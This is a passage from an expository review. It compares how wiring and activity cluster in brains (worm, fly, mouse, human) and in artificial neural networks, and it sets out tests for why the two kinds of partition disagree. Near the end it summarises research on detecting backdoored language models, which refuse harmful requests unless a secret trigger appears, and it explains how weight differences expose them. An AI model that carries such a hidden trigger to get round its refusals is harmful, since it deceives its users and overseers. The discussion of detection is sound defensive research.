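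Researchers can also look for a single compromise partition that suits both networks, as Diez, Bonifazi and colleagues (2015) did in *A novel brain partition highlights the modular skeleton shared by structure and function*. Such a partition can be useful even if it is not the best one for either network, but its existence doesn't show that the two best partitions agree.

### Differences between regions

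A single score for the whole brain hides large differences between regions. According to the summary in *Group-common and individual-specific effects of structure–function coupling in human brain networks*, structural and functional connectivity match more closely in regions that handle sensation and movement than in association cortex, which combines information from many sources. In *Decoupling of brain function from structure reveals regional behavioral specialization in humans*, Preti and Van De Ville (2019) found that the match varies along a gradient from basic sensory functions to complex thinking. Activity in some regions followed the wiring more closely than realistic surrogate data did, and activity in others followed it less closely.

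The best way to predict activity from wiring also differs between regions. Zamani Esfahlani, Faskowitz and colleagues (2022) tested many communication models and found that most did poorly when applied to the whole brain. Choosing a model for each region improved the predictions, but more in some regions than in others. Some of the disagreement in whole-brain studies may therefore come from assuming that signals spread the same way everywhere.

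The match between wiring and activity also varies over time. *Time-resolved structure-function coupling in brain networks* (Liu, Vázquez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) estimated it from moment to moment. It was stable at both ends of the gradient and changed most in between, particularly in regions involved in directing attention. The physical connections can hardly have changed during a scan, so the variation must come from the activity or from errors in measuring it.

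### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Human studies use indirect measures of both wiring and activity, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between the two is real or due to poor measurement. In *C. elegans*, researchers can identify each neuron and match it to the same neuron in the connectome. They first did this with whole-brain recordings in 2021 and found no correlation between wiring and activity, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. An independent team got the same result a year later. However, these recordings only covered neurons that happened to be active.

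In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) modified worms so that light could activate a chosen neuron while a fluorescent protein showed the activity of the others. Every 30 seconds, they stimulated another neuron for a fraction of a second. The combined results from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head.

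Only 1,310 pairs of neurons, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Directly connected pairs were more likely to pass, and the chance fell as the shortest route between the two neurons grew longer. But the shortest route averaged 2.1 steps in pairs that responded, so many signals must have travelled through other neurons or outside the wiring. Many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

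Randi and colleagues simulated the worm's brain to see what the wiring alone would predict. They used the number of synapses as the strength of each connection and estimated its sign from gene expression. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the predictions were poor overall. Their $R^2$ was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

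Wrong signs and strengths caused part of the mismatch. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but in fact excites it with another. Fitting the signs and strengths to the measured responses while keeping the connections fixed improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

Neurons can also bypass the wiring by releasing molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. Randi and colleagues tested 18 mutant worms that cannot release these molecules normally. The mutants had fewer responding pairs, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better. In normal worms, stimulating a neuron called RID strongly activated three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs that probably communicate only through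 neuropeptides, and this is likely an undercount.

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps possible neuropeptide links between neurons, which may connect a large part of the nervous system. The Transmitter reports that a neuron has, on average, more of these links than synaptic ones. However, some of the mapped links may be inactive, and the map gives little information about how much each one matters.

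Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons would have correlated activity in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, while the simulated brain did better because it included indirect routes. Predictions from the measured responses were the most accurate.

### The worm's two sets of communities

Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, clustered the worm's wiring network and its signalling network, then directly compared the membership of the clusters. Both networks contained the same 188 neurons, with 3,250 links in the wiring network and 1,151 in the signalling network. The researchers counted each link as either present or absent.

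A stochastic block model, which groups neurons with similar patterns of connection, divided the wiring network into 20 communities and the signalling network into six. Unlike a method based on n-cut or modularity, it can find groups whose members mainly connect to another group, as well as densely connected groups. The wiring network still had more communities when the thresholds were adjusted to give both networks the same density.

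The adjusted Rand index between the two partitions was 0.105. Given the community sizes, it could not have exceeded 0.45 even if every wiring community had fitted inside a signalling community, but 0.105 is still a poor match. When the researchers forced both networks into six communities, the index was 0.002, and with 20 it was 0.014.

The main exception was the pharynx, the organ the worm uses to pump in food. One signalling community has 17 neurons, and 15 of them belong to a wiring community of 20 that contains the pharyngeal neurons. Dvali and colleagues published the members of each community, and recalculating the index from these lists without the 20 neurons in that wiring community lowers it from 0.105 to 0.06.

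The pharynx is unusually isolated, with only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. This is consistent with Béna and Goodman's finding that modules in artificial networks specialised only when very few connections joined them. But even the pharynx is less separate in the signalling network than in the wiring.

The wiring and signalling networks differed in other ways too. Most of the worm's neurons come in left–right pairs. The two members of a pair were 38 times as likely to be in the same community as in different ones in the wiring network, but only twice as likely in the signalling network. Both networks had a core of highly connected neurons that also connect to one another, but only two neurons, AVEL and AVER, belonged to both cores. The correlation between a neuron's number of wiring links and its number of signalling links was just 0.22.

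In both networks, many communities contained more neurons of one type, such as sensory or motor neurons, than expected by chance. One signalling community contained most of the main smell-sensing neurons and all but one of a group of neurons that control movement, which could reflect a pathway from sensing to acting. Both partitions may therefore be informative, like the activity and influence splits of the four-unit network.

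Some of the disagreement must still be measurement error. Randi and colleagues never tested a third of the pairs, and their strict test misses weak responses. Inhibition is hard to detect in a neuron that is already quiet. Neurons observed more often also had more signalling links (correlation 0.71), though this could not fully explain the highly connected core. Treating every link as present or absent also discards its strength and sign.

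### Poor agreement, good prediction

Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, show that the worm's signals are substantially related to its wiring. They fitted the stimulation data with a model in which neurons could affect each other directly only where the connectome has a synapse, and they estimated the strength of each connection from the recordings.

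The model predicted responses in worms that the researchers had not used to fit it. Its predictions matched the responses 92% as well as repeated measurements of the responses matched each other. It also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, using routes through other neurons. Models with the same number of connections but a shuffled connectome did much worse, and adding connections that are not in the connectome didn't help.

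The 92% score is relative to how well the measurements repeat, not to perfect prediction. For example, if responses in one group of worms had a correlation of 0.5 with those in another, a model could score 92% with a correlation of 0.46. This variation between worms could also hide some signalling outside the synapses. Creamer told The Transmitter that such signalling might not account for most communication but could be very important for particular pairs of neurons.

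This result is consistent with the poor match between communities, which comes from the same worms and the same lab. Wiring can determine where signals go even when clusters of the wiring differ from clusters of the signals, because signals also depend on connection strengths and combine contributions from many routes. A low adjusted Rand index between a weight-based and a function-based partition is therefore poor evidence that weights don't determine function. In an artificial network, the weights do determine function, given the inputs.

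*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) calls the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour in the worm unresolved. It also describes evidence that neurons that are highly connected in the wiring matter for correlated activity across the brain, and that inhibiting several of them disrupts these correlations.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used wiring to predict neural activity in a fly without fitting their model to recordings. They built an artificial network with the connections of part of the fly's visual system. They did not know all the properties of the neurons and synapses, so they set the missing values by training the network to detect motion. They report that the activity of the model neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The method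 worked better when connections were sparse, perhaps because fewer sets of values then allow the network to do the task.

The fly's wiring alone was not enough, because the researchers also had to know what the circuit was for. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about the whole fly brain in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*. The connectome shows the paths by which neurons can affect each other, but not how strongly they do so in a living fly. The paper proposes measuring this with stimulation experiments.

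Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* that mouse neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected, both within and between visual areas. They used data from the MICrONS project, which recorded neurons in a mouse while it watched videos and then mapped the wiring of the same piece of brain with an electron microscope (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). Similarity in the visual features that neurons responded to predicted connections even after the researchers accounted for how close the neurons' branches came to each other.

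Ding and colleagues found the same tendency in recurrent artificial networks trained on a simple classification task. Removing connections between similar units harmed performance more than removing random ones. Patterns of connection and activity are therefore related in both kinds of network, at least for pairs of units.

Similar neurons can be more likely to connect even if clustering by wiring and clustering by function produce different groups. Suppose that similar neurons have a 12% chance of being connected and dissimilar neurons a 10% chance. With enough pairs, researchers could reliably detect the difference. But a neuron would still have many connections to neurons unlike it, and the wiring clusters might reflect some other pattern, such as distance. Ding and colleagues tested a rule about connections and did not measure how well two partitions agree.

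### How far the analogy goes

Errors in measurement can make wiring and function look less alike than they are. If $r$ is the true correlation between structural and functional connectivity, and each measurement contains independent random error, the observed correlation is about

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{R_S R_F}$$

where $R_S$ and $R_F$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, the correlations one would get by repeating each of them. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation would be only 0.52. This covers random error only. A systematic bias could push the result in either direction, as the distance problem shows.

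An artificial network's weights are known exactly, including their signs, so $R_S$ is 1 and the observed correlation in this example would be 0.67. Its units also have no unmapped chemical routes for communication. Missing or mismeasured wiring therefore cannot explain a disagreement between its weight-based and function-based partitions. The function-based partition can still contain error, because researchers test a limited sample of inputs and clustering algorithms involve randomness.

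Simulations confirm that functional networks can differ from the wiring even when the wiring is known exactly. Akin, Onderdonk and Guo (2017), in *Effects of local network topology on the functional reconstruction of spiking neural network models*, simulated networks of 100 neurons, checked against larger ones of 1,024, and built functional networks from the neurons' activity. These networks linked some neurons that had no synapse between them and missed some synapses that did exist. Certain arrangements of three neurons produced particular functional links more often than chance would, so the errors were not random. The researchers also describe an earlier simulation in which another team recovered up to 80% of the synapses from activity with few false links, so the size of the difference depends on the network and the method.

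Most connectomes contain less information than the weight graph of an artificial network. A connectome that records each synapse only as present or absent is like a pruned network whose remaining weights are unknown. In the networks of Filan and colleagues, those weights also affected clusterability. A connectome can also include synapses that carry no signal, and according to The Transmitter, these silent synapses appear to be widespread in mice.

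The numbers from brain studies therefore shouldn't be used to predict results for artificial networks. The worm's index of 0.105 reflects missing connection strengths, missed responses and chemical signals, as well as any real difference between wiring and function. In human studies, the units are whole regions with millions of neurons, and the activity usually comes from people at rest, which has no obvious equivalent in an image classifier.

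Structural clusters also have advantages in brains that they lack in artificial networks. Long fibres take a lot of material and energy to build and maintain. Seguin and colleagues explain that neuroscientists think compact clusters reduce these demands and may limit the spread of disease. Some of the brain's wiring would then follow distance instead of function. In an ordinary artificial network, a weight uses the same resources whichever units it connects, so distance doesn't make weight-based and function-based clusterings disagree unless a researcher places the units on a grid and penalises long connections.

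## Finding the cause of a disagreement

The weight-based and function-based partitions of an artificial network can disagree because the inputs are correlated, signals take indirect paths, some large weights have no effect, or a function is spread over many units. The clustering method may also cause the disagreement. A researcher who has the trained network can test each explanation by changing one thing and clustering again.

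### Correlated inputs

For a layer with weight matrix $W$ and inputs $x$, the hidden units' totals are $z = Wx$ before the network replaces negative ones with zero. (A bias would shift them without changing their covariance.) If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and angle brackets stand for an average over the data, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z)=\big\langle W(x-\bar x)(x-\bar x)^{\top}W^{\top}\big\rangle = W\Sigma W^{\top}$$

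The covariance of two hidden units therefore depends on the data as well as the weights. Suppose one unit reads only pixel 1, with a weight of 2, and another reads only pixel 2, with a weight of 3. Both pixels have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Then

$$W\Sigma W^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&5.4\\5.4&9\end{pmatrix}$$

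Dividing the covariance, 5.4, by the product of the standard deviations, 2 and 3, gives a correlation of 0.9. The units share no inputs. If they also feed different outputs, they lie in separate pieces of the weight graph, but clustering by activity would still pair them.

Weaker correlations between inputs can have the same effect because they add up. If two units each sum ten pixels, with none in common, and every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.5, the units have a correlation of 0.91. This is common in photographs because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

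When totals are normally distributed and centred on zero, replacing the negative ones with zero weakens negative correlations more than positive ones. A correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.87, but −0.9 becomes −0.45. Two units that respond in opposite ways can therefore look much less related after this step. *From the statistics of connectivity to the statistics of spike times* (2017) gives a similar rule for spiking neurons, in which the covariance of two outputs is the covariance of their inputs multiplied by each neuron's gain (how strongly its output responds to its input).

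One test is to whiten the inputs, transforming them to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. $\Sigma$ is then the identity matrix, and the covariance of the totals becomes $WW^{\top}$, which measures only how similar the units' incoming weights are. In the example, the correlation falls from 0.9 to zero. If the activity-based clusters move towards the weight-based ones after whitening, the correlated inputs were at least part of the cause.

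Whitened photographs are very different from the training data, so the network's later layers may behave oddly. The first layer also creates new correlations, so the inputs to later layers are correlated even when the pixels are not. A less disruptive test is to repeat the clustering on realistic data with different correlations, such as pairs of unrelated digits instead of pairs of identical ones.

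The data can also leave some weights undetermined. In *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020) describe a unit with two inputs that outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when the first is 1 and the second is −1. Weights of (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) all produce these responses, because the unit outputs 0 when its weighted sum is negative. A weight graph would link the unit equally to both inputs in the first case, only to the second input in the second case, and unequally to both in the third. Testing the unit with a first input of 0 and a second input of 1 would distinguish the three cases, because the outputs would be 0.5, 1 and 2.

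Activity still constrains the weights in this example. Every solution has a weight of at least 0.5 on the second input, so that connection must exist. Biswas and Fitzgerald derive conditions under which a connection is certain in larger networks. When those conditions fail, a mismatch between weights and activity may arise only because the test inputs were too few or too similar.

### Indirect paths

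A weight records the direct effect of one unit on another, but activity also reflects effects that pass through other units. A linear recurrent network shows how. If each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the other units' activity plus some noise of its own, then

$$x=Wx+\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad (I-W)\,x=\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=(I-W)^{-1}\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$. If the noise has covariance $S$, the activity has covariance

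$$C=(I-W)^{-1}\,S\,(I-W)^{-\top}$$

If every eigenvalue of $W$ has a magnitude below 1, the inverse $(I-W)^{-1}$ equals $I+W+W^2+W^3+\dots$, where the entries of $W^n$ add up all paths of $n$ steps. In a feedforward network, the series stops after the last layer. For the first hidden layer of such a network, with correlated inputs and no noise in the hidden units, the formula reduces to $W\Sigma W^{\top}$.

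Consider a chain in which unit 1 drives unit 2 and unit 2 drives unit 3, both with a weight of 1. Each unit has independent noise with a variance of 1. The activities are $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3$, so

$$(I-W)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&2&2\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Units 1 and 3 have no direct connection, but the correlation between them is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. The two direct connections have the same weight but produce different correlations, 0.71 between units 1 and 2 and 0.82 between units 2 and 3, because noise accumulates along the chain.

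*How Structure Determines Correlations in Neuronal Networks* (Pernice, Staude and colleagues, 2011) uses the same kind of series for networks of spiking neurons. Each term represents a source neuron with one path to each member of a pair, and the pair's correlation is the sum of these terms over all sources and path lengths. How far indirect effects reach depends on the largest eigenvalue. The contribution of five-step paths shrinks to roughly 0.5⁵, or 3%, if the eigenvalue is 0.5, but only to about 77% if it is 0.95. If it is 1 or more, the series doesn't converge, and a correlation can no longer be divided among paths in this way.

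Indirect effects can also reverse the expected sign of a correlation. Dahmen, Layer and colleagues (2022), in *Global organization of neuronal activity only requires unstructured local connectivity*, recorded about 130 neurons at a time in the motor cortex of resting macaques. Some pairs of excitatory neurons had negative correlations, although a direct connection or a shared input would produce a positive one. A path through an inhibitory neuron can explain this. Direct connections reach only 0.1 to 0.4 millimetres, but the spread of the covariances decreased with distance over a scale of about 1 millimetre. They also found different patterns at different stages of a reaching task, which they explain by changes in how strongly each neuron passes signals on.

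The formula for $C$ assumes a linear network, but *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) derives a version for linear networks and notes that it is also a very good approximation for many nonlinear ones. *Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) compares a nonlinear version with simulations of networks with random weights. The nonlinear formula matches the covariance for each individual weight matrix, not just on average, and the error shrinks as the network grows. The match could be worse in a trained network, where the weights are not random.

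A researcher can test for indirect paths by comparing direct weights with total influence. In the linear case, total influence is $(I-W)^{-1}-I$. In a real network, the researcher can estimate it by nudging each unit slightly and measuring how much the others change. The table shows the results this would give for four pairs of units, with all weights and noise variances equal to 1. Partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two units after accounting for every other unit in the network.

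| Pair of units | Direct weight | Total influence | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 of the chain | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Units 1 and 3 of the chain | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Two units driven by a third | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two units that drive a third | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

If clusters based on total influence match the activity-based clusters much better than clusters based on direct weights do, indirect paths are a likely cause. But this test misses pairs of units driven by a third unit, since neither unit in the pair influences the other. To include such pairs, the researcher can put the weights into the formula for $C$, assume independent noise, and cluster the result. A good match with the activity-based clusters would mean that the weights explain the activity, and that the first weight-based clustering failed because it used only direct connections.

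Partial correlation instead removes indirect effects from the activity. It correctly gives zero for the ends of the chain and for two units driven by a third, but it creates a false link between two units that drive a third. It also requires each unit to have its own noise, which units in an ordinary feedforward network lack. *Differential Covariance* (2017) uses timing, by comparing one neuron's activity with how fast another's is changing. In the paper's example of one neuron driving two others, this removes the false link between those two.

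### Large weights that do nothing

A large weight has no effect if the unit it comes from is never active, or if the unit it feeds stays at zero whenever the first is active. Such weights can arise in superposition, when a network stores more features (directions that each stand for something recognisable) than it has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others, and reading one of the overlapping features also picks up some of the other.

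Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using small networks that compress their inputs into fewer dimensions and then copy them to the output. In one setting, the features formed regular pentagons, with five directions equally spaced in a plane. If each direction has length 1, the effective weight from a feature to its own copy is 1. The weights to the copies of its two neighbours are cos 72°, or 0.31, and those to the other two are cos 144°, or −0.81. Only the first of these five weights is useful for copying the feature, but two of the others are nearly as large in magnitude.

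Olah and colleagues call such weights interference weights. They can do little harm if the features are rarely active together, because the network replaces negative totals with zero and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones. But a graph of absolute weights would include the −0.81 as a strong connection. Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem, because useful and useless weights overlapped in size in a more complicated network with 128 features in 16 dimensions.

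*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson calculated about 331 million "virtual weights", which describe the effects of tokens, positions and features on one another and on the predicted next token. For the token "IN", the largest direct weight to a next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse.

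A weight's effectiveness estimates how much removing it would change the model's predictions on the training data. The weight from "IN" to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved "E", the correct ending of "ACETYLCHOLINE", into second place. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, while removing the smallest 70% raised it much more.

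Weight size is not always misleading, since the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were also among the most helpful. Removing interference also did not leave a simple network, because roughly half of the virtual weights in a random sample lowered the loss on average. Both studies examined connections between features, but neither clustered those connections. They therefore show that useless weights can distort a weight graph, but not how much those weights change a partition.

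A cheaper test than removing weights is to multiply each one by how often both of its ends are active together. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations at the two ends and are never negative, one version is

$$\widetilde W_{ij}=W_{ij}\,\frac{\langle a_i a_j\rangle}{\langle a_i\rangle}$$

where $i$ is the receiving end. Suppose activations are always 0 or 1 and the receiving unit is active on 2% of inputs. A weight of 0.8 from a unit that is active with it on 0.01% of inputs becomes 0.004. A weight of 0.3 from a unit that is active with it on 1% of inputs becomes 0.15. If the two partitions agree better after this correction, idle weights may have been the problem.

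The test's correction puts activity into the weight graph, which is a serious flaw here because even random weights would then produce clusters that resemble the activity-based ones. The researcher should therefore shuffle the weights, apply the same correction and measure the agreement again. Only improvement beyond that of the shuffled weights counts as evidence. The correction also discards important inhibitory connections, since a unit that reliably silences another is never active at the same time as it. Ablating a sample of the discarded weights would show whether this has happened.

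Researchers can also use retraining as a check if they can match features between networks. Olah and colleagues trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random seeds. Useful weights were consistently positive in both networks of a pair, while interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

### Functions that lie along directions

A partition of units can fail because the functions don't belong to units at all. Suppose a network needs two quantities, $a$ for one task and $b$ for another, and stores them as

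$$h_1=a+b,\qquad h_2=a-b$$

Removing either unit damages both tasks. But $h_1+h_2$ equals $2a$ and $h_1-h_2$ equals $2b$, so rotating the axes by 45° separates the tasks perfectly. The two units also have identical absolute weights from $a$ and $b$, so a weight graph gives no basis for distinguishing them. Their correlation is zero if $a$ and $b$ are independent with equal variance, and 0.8 if the variance of $a$ is nine times that of $b$. Clustering by activity could therefore separate or combine the units, depending on the data, but neither result would correctly identify the tasks.

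If the network stored $h_1=a$ and $h_2=a+b$ instead, the directions needed to read $a$ and $b$ would not be perpendicular. A rotation could not separate them, but a general linear map could, because it can also stretch and skew the axes. Saha and colleagues used this hierarchy to look for separate functions, first in sets of units, then in perpendicular directions after a rotation, and finally in directions given by a general linear map.

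At each level, they removed the part assigned to one task and measured the fall in accuracy on both tasks, then did the same with the part assigned to the other. Their double dissociation index is high only if each removal harms its own task and spares the other:

$$\mathrm{DDI}=\max\{0,\ \min(s_1,s_2)-\max(c_1,c_2)\}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two losses on the intended tasks, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two collateral losses. If the intended losses are 60 and 50 percentage points and the collateral losses are 10 and 5, the index is 0.50 − 0.10, or 0.40. A single weak or careless ablation is enough to bring it down.

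The main test used 256-unit recurrent networks and two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used tanh as their activation function, and others used softplus, which is smooth and has no upper limit.

| How the tasks were separated | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
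| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks separated the tasks at every level. In the tanh networks, removing units did at least as much collateral as intended damage, and searching for a better choice of units raised the index only to 0.08. The general linear map scores slightly below the rotation in the softplus column, although every rotation is also a linear map, so the search evidently doesn't always find the best solution. Small differences between levels therefore mean little.

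The search also used the correct answers for each task, so it may have created the separation. It adjusted the map until one part of the activity was enough to produce the answers for the first task and another part was enough for the second, and it saved the versions that did best on a rough measure of double dissociation. In 256 dimensions, such a search could find directions that fit chance patterns in the training trials, or that carry information the network never uses.

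The ablations address both problems. Saha and colleagues ran them on 500 new trials per task, so a map that fitted only chance features of the old trials would have failed. They removed the chosen part at every time step and let the network run to its usual output, so removing unused information would have had little effect. This removal test matters because, in a related experiment on networks that had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, single directions predicted the motion and colour signals well ($R^2$ of about 0.77), but removing any of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

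To test whether the same search would succeed on any network and any pair of tasks, which new trials can't show, Saha and colleagues tried pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay. The index never exceeded 0.052, even with the best settings. The 0.47 for tanh networks is probably slightly inflated because it was also the best of several settings, but the pairs that share a computation had the same advantage and still scored far lower.

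In ten of the motion-and-colour networks, the learned maps averaged an index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. This is strong evidence that the search finds a separation that already exists in the network. But these controls used the ten networks, not the ones in the table, so the best control for the table's results is the failure on overlapping tasks.

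The evidence from larger models is weaker. In the image model Swin-Base, a general linear map separated a picture's content from its artistic style far better than any choice of units did. Saha and colleagues tested this by checking which images ended up close together, not by ablation, so their result doesn't show that the model uses the two parts separately.

To apply this test to a disagreement between partitions, a researcher can compare the best double dissociation from sets of units with the best one after a rotation or linear map, using new trials and shuffled answers as controls. If a double dissociation appears only after the rotation or map, neither partition of units describes the functions well, and making the partitions agree more would not help. Clustering the weights after rewriting them in the new coordinates may not help either, because functions such as tanh act on each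 unit separately and so mix the new directions in ways that a weight matrix doesn't capture.

### Choices in the method

Some disagreements come entirely from how the researcher builds the graphs and clusters them. Normalisation alone can change a unit's closest partner. Suppose unit A has a standard deviation of 10, and units B and C have standard deviations of 1. The correlation is 0.3 between A and B and 0.9 between B and C. The covariances are then 3 and 0.9, so B's closest partner is A before normalisation and C after it.

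Neither version is always right, so a researcher should run both, as Lange and colleagues did, and trust only the clusters that appear in both results, unless there is a clear reason to care about the size of the variations. Rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can also change a weight-based partition without changing what the network computes, so the same approach applies there.

The number of clusters, $k$, needs a similar check, because two methods can seem to disagree when one has only split the other's clusters into smaller ones. Running both methods with every $k$ from 2 to 20 would show whether the disagreement persists when the numbers of clusters match. But this produces 361 combinations, and some will agree well by luck. A researcher who reports the best combination should also shuffle the labels, repeat the search over all 361, and use the best agreement found as the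 baseline.

### Which differences are real

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated inputs | Whiten the inputs or change the data | Activity-based clusters move towards weight-based ones | A real difference, but only for that kind of data |
| Indirect paths | Cluster total influence, or the covariance that the weights predict | Agreement with activity rises | A real difference between direct wiring and its overall effect |
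| Idle weights | Weight connections by joint activity | Agreement rises more than with shuffled weights | Mostly an artefact of counting weights that do nothing |
| Functions along directions | Compare ablations of units and of directions on new trials | Only directions give a double dissociation | Real functions that no partition of units describes |
| Method | Vary the scaling, normalisation and $k$ | The disagreement comes and goes | An artefact |

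Idle weights are a borderline case because they have little effect on ordinary inputs, but an unusual input could activate both of the units that an idle weight connects, a combination not tested in training. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. A researcher looking for such failures should keep these weights in the graph, even if they make it a worse guide to normal behaviour.

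The clustering method is worth varying first, because this takes little effort and an unstable partition makes the other tests hard to interpret. Several causes can operate at once, so a small improvement from correcting one doesn't mean that it is unimportant. For example, whitening the inputs may improve agreement only slightly if indirect paths also separate the partitions. Applying the corrections together as well as separately would show how much of the disagreement they remove in combination.

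Some disagreement can remain after all of these tests. In the four-unit network with two correct groupings, the inputs are independent, every weight matters and each unit has a clear role, but grouping by activity and grouping by influence still produce different clusters. Clustering the incoming and outgoing weights separately shows why. The units that are active together have matching incoming weights, and the units that affect the same output have matching outgoing weights. A single partition of the whole weight graph has to combine these two patterns, so it can't match both.

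## Choosing units for interpretability analysis

Two sound partitions of the same network can disagree, so a researcher has to decide which groups of units to analyse. They can start with groups based on weights, start with groups based on function, or keep several partitions and use each for a different question.

### Starting from the weights

Function-based groups miss behaviour that the test inputs never trigger. This matters most when someone may have put a backdoor in the model, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. According to *Weight Oracles* (2026), methods based on activations can't find hidden behaviour unless the researcher knows which inputs to try. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) also criticises these methods for needing large datasets, and says that sparse autoencoders trained on similar data can learn entirely different features.

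Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Watch the Weights*, using a language model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They looked for the directions along which the model's activations varied most. These directions separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts when the data included 313 prompts with the trigger, but not when it included only ten. Someone checking an unfamiliar model may have no such prompts.

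Zhong and Raghunathan instead subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights. If $\Delta W$ is the difference for one weight matrix, fine-tuning changed that matrix's output on activations $a$ by $\Delta W a$. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$ finds the directions in which the output changed most. They monitored 20 directions per matrix and flagged text whose activations aligned unusually strongly with one of them. Across nine backdoor set-ups, this method caught 93% to 100% of the triggered responses, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

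This is good evidence for looking at weights, but the task is narrow. Comparing the fine-tuned weights with the base model's isolates what fine-tuning changed. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others. The method also finds directions instead of groups of units, and monitoring those directions still requires running the model.

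Without a base model, the weights are hard to analyze because many of them do nothing on ordinary inputs. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) also points out that a weight matrix can be divided in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which of the resulting parts the model uses.

Arguably, the weights only need to suggest candidates. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way to describe the features of a transcoder, a network that imitates a block of neurons using features that are rarely active. The researchers keep only the connections that are far stronger than the rest and list the tokens they point to. They then run each token through the model and drop any that don't activate the feature. This check needs no dataset, but it only works for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context.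 For other features, the researchers record activity instead.

### Starting from function

Lange and colleagues assume that modular wiring is useful only insofar as it supports distinct functions. They add that distinct functions often have to share information, so strict boundaries in the wiring could be counterproductive. For example, knowing what an object is helps to locate it in a cluttered picture. A network that identifies and locates objects well might therefore have strong connections between the units for each task, and a method that looks for weakly linked groups would merge the two sets of units.

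Clustering units by function gives results that depend on the inputs used, but for many purposes this matters little. For example, a company that wants to know how removing some units would affect its customers can test the model on a sample of their requests. The dependence on inputs is a problem for backdoors, because no sample of ordinary requests will contain the trigger.

Starting from function also doesn't settle which partition to use, since Lange and colleagues themselves found that upstream and downstream clusters hardly agree.

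### Matching the partition to the question

If the groupings help answer different questions, a researcher can keep more than one. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show that this can be useful. They tried to steer the writing of two Gemma-2 models towards a topic by amplifying one sparse autoencoder feature at a time.

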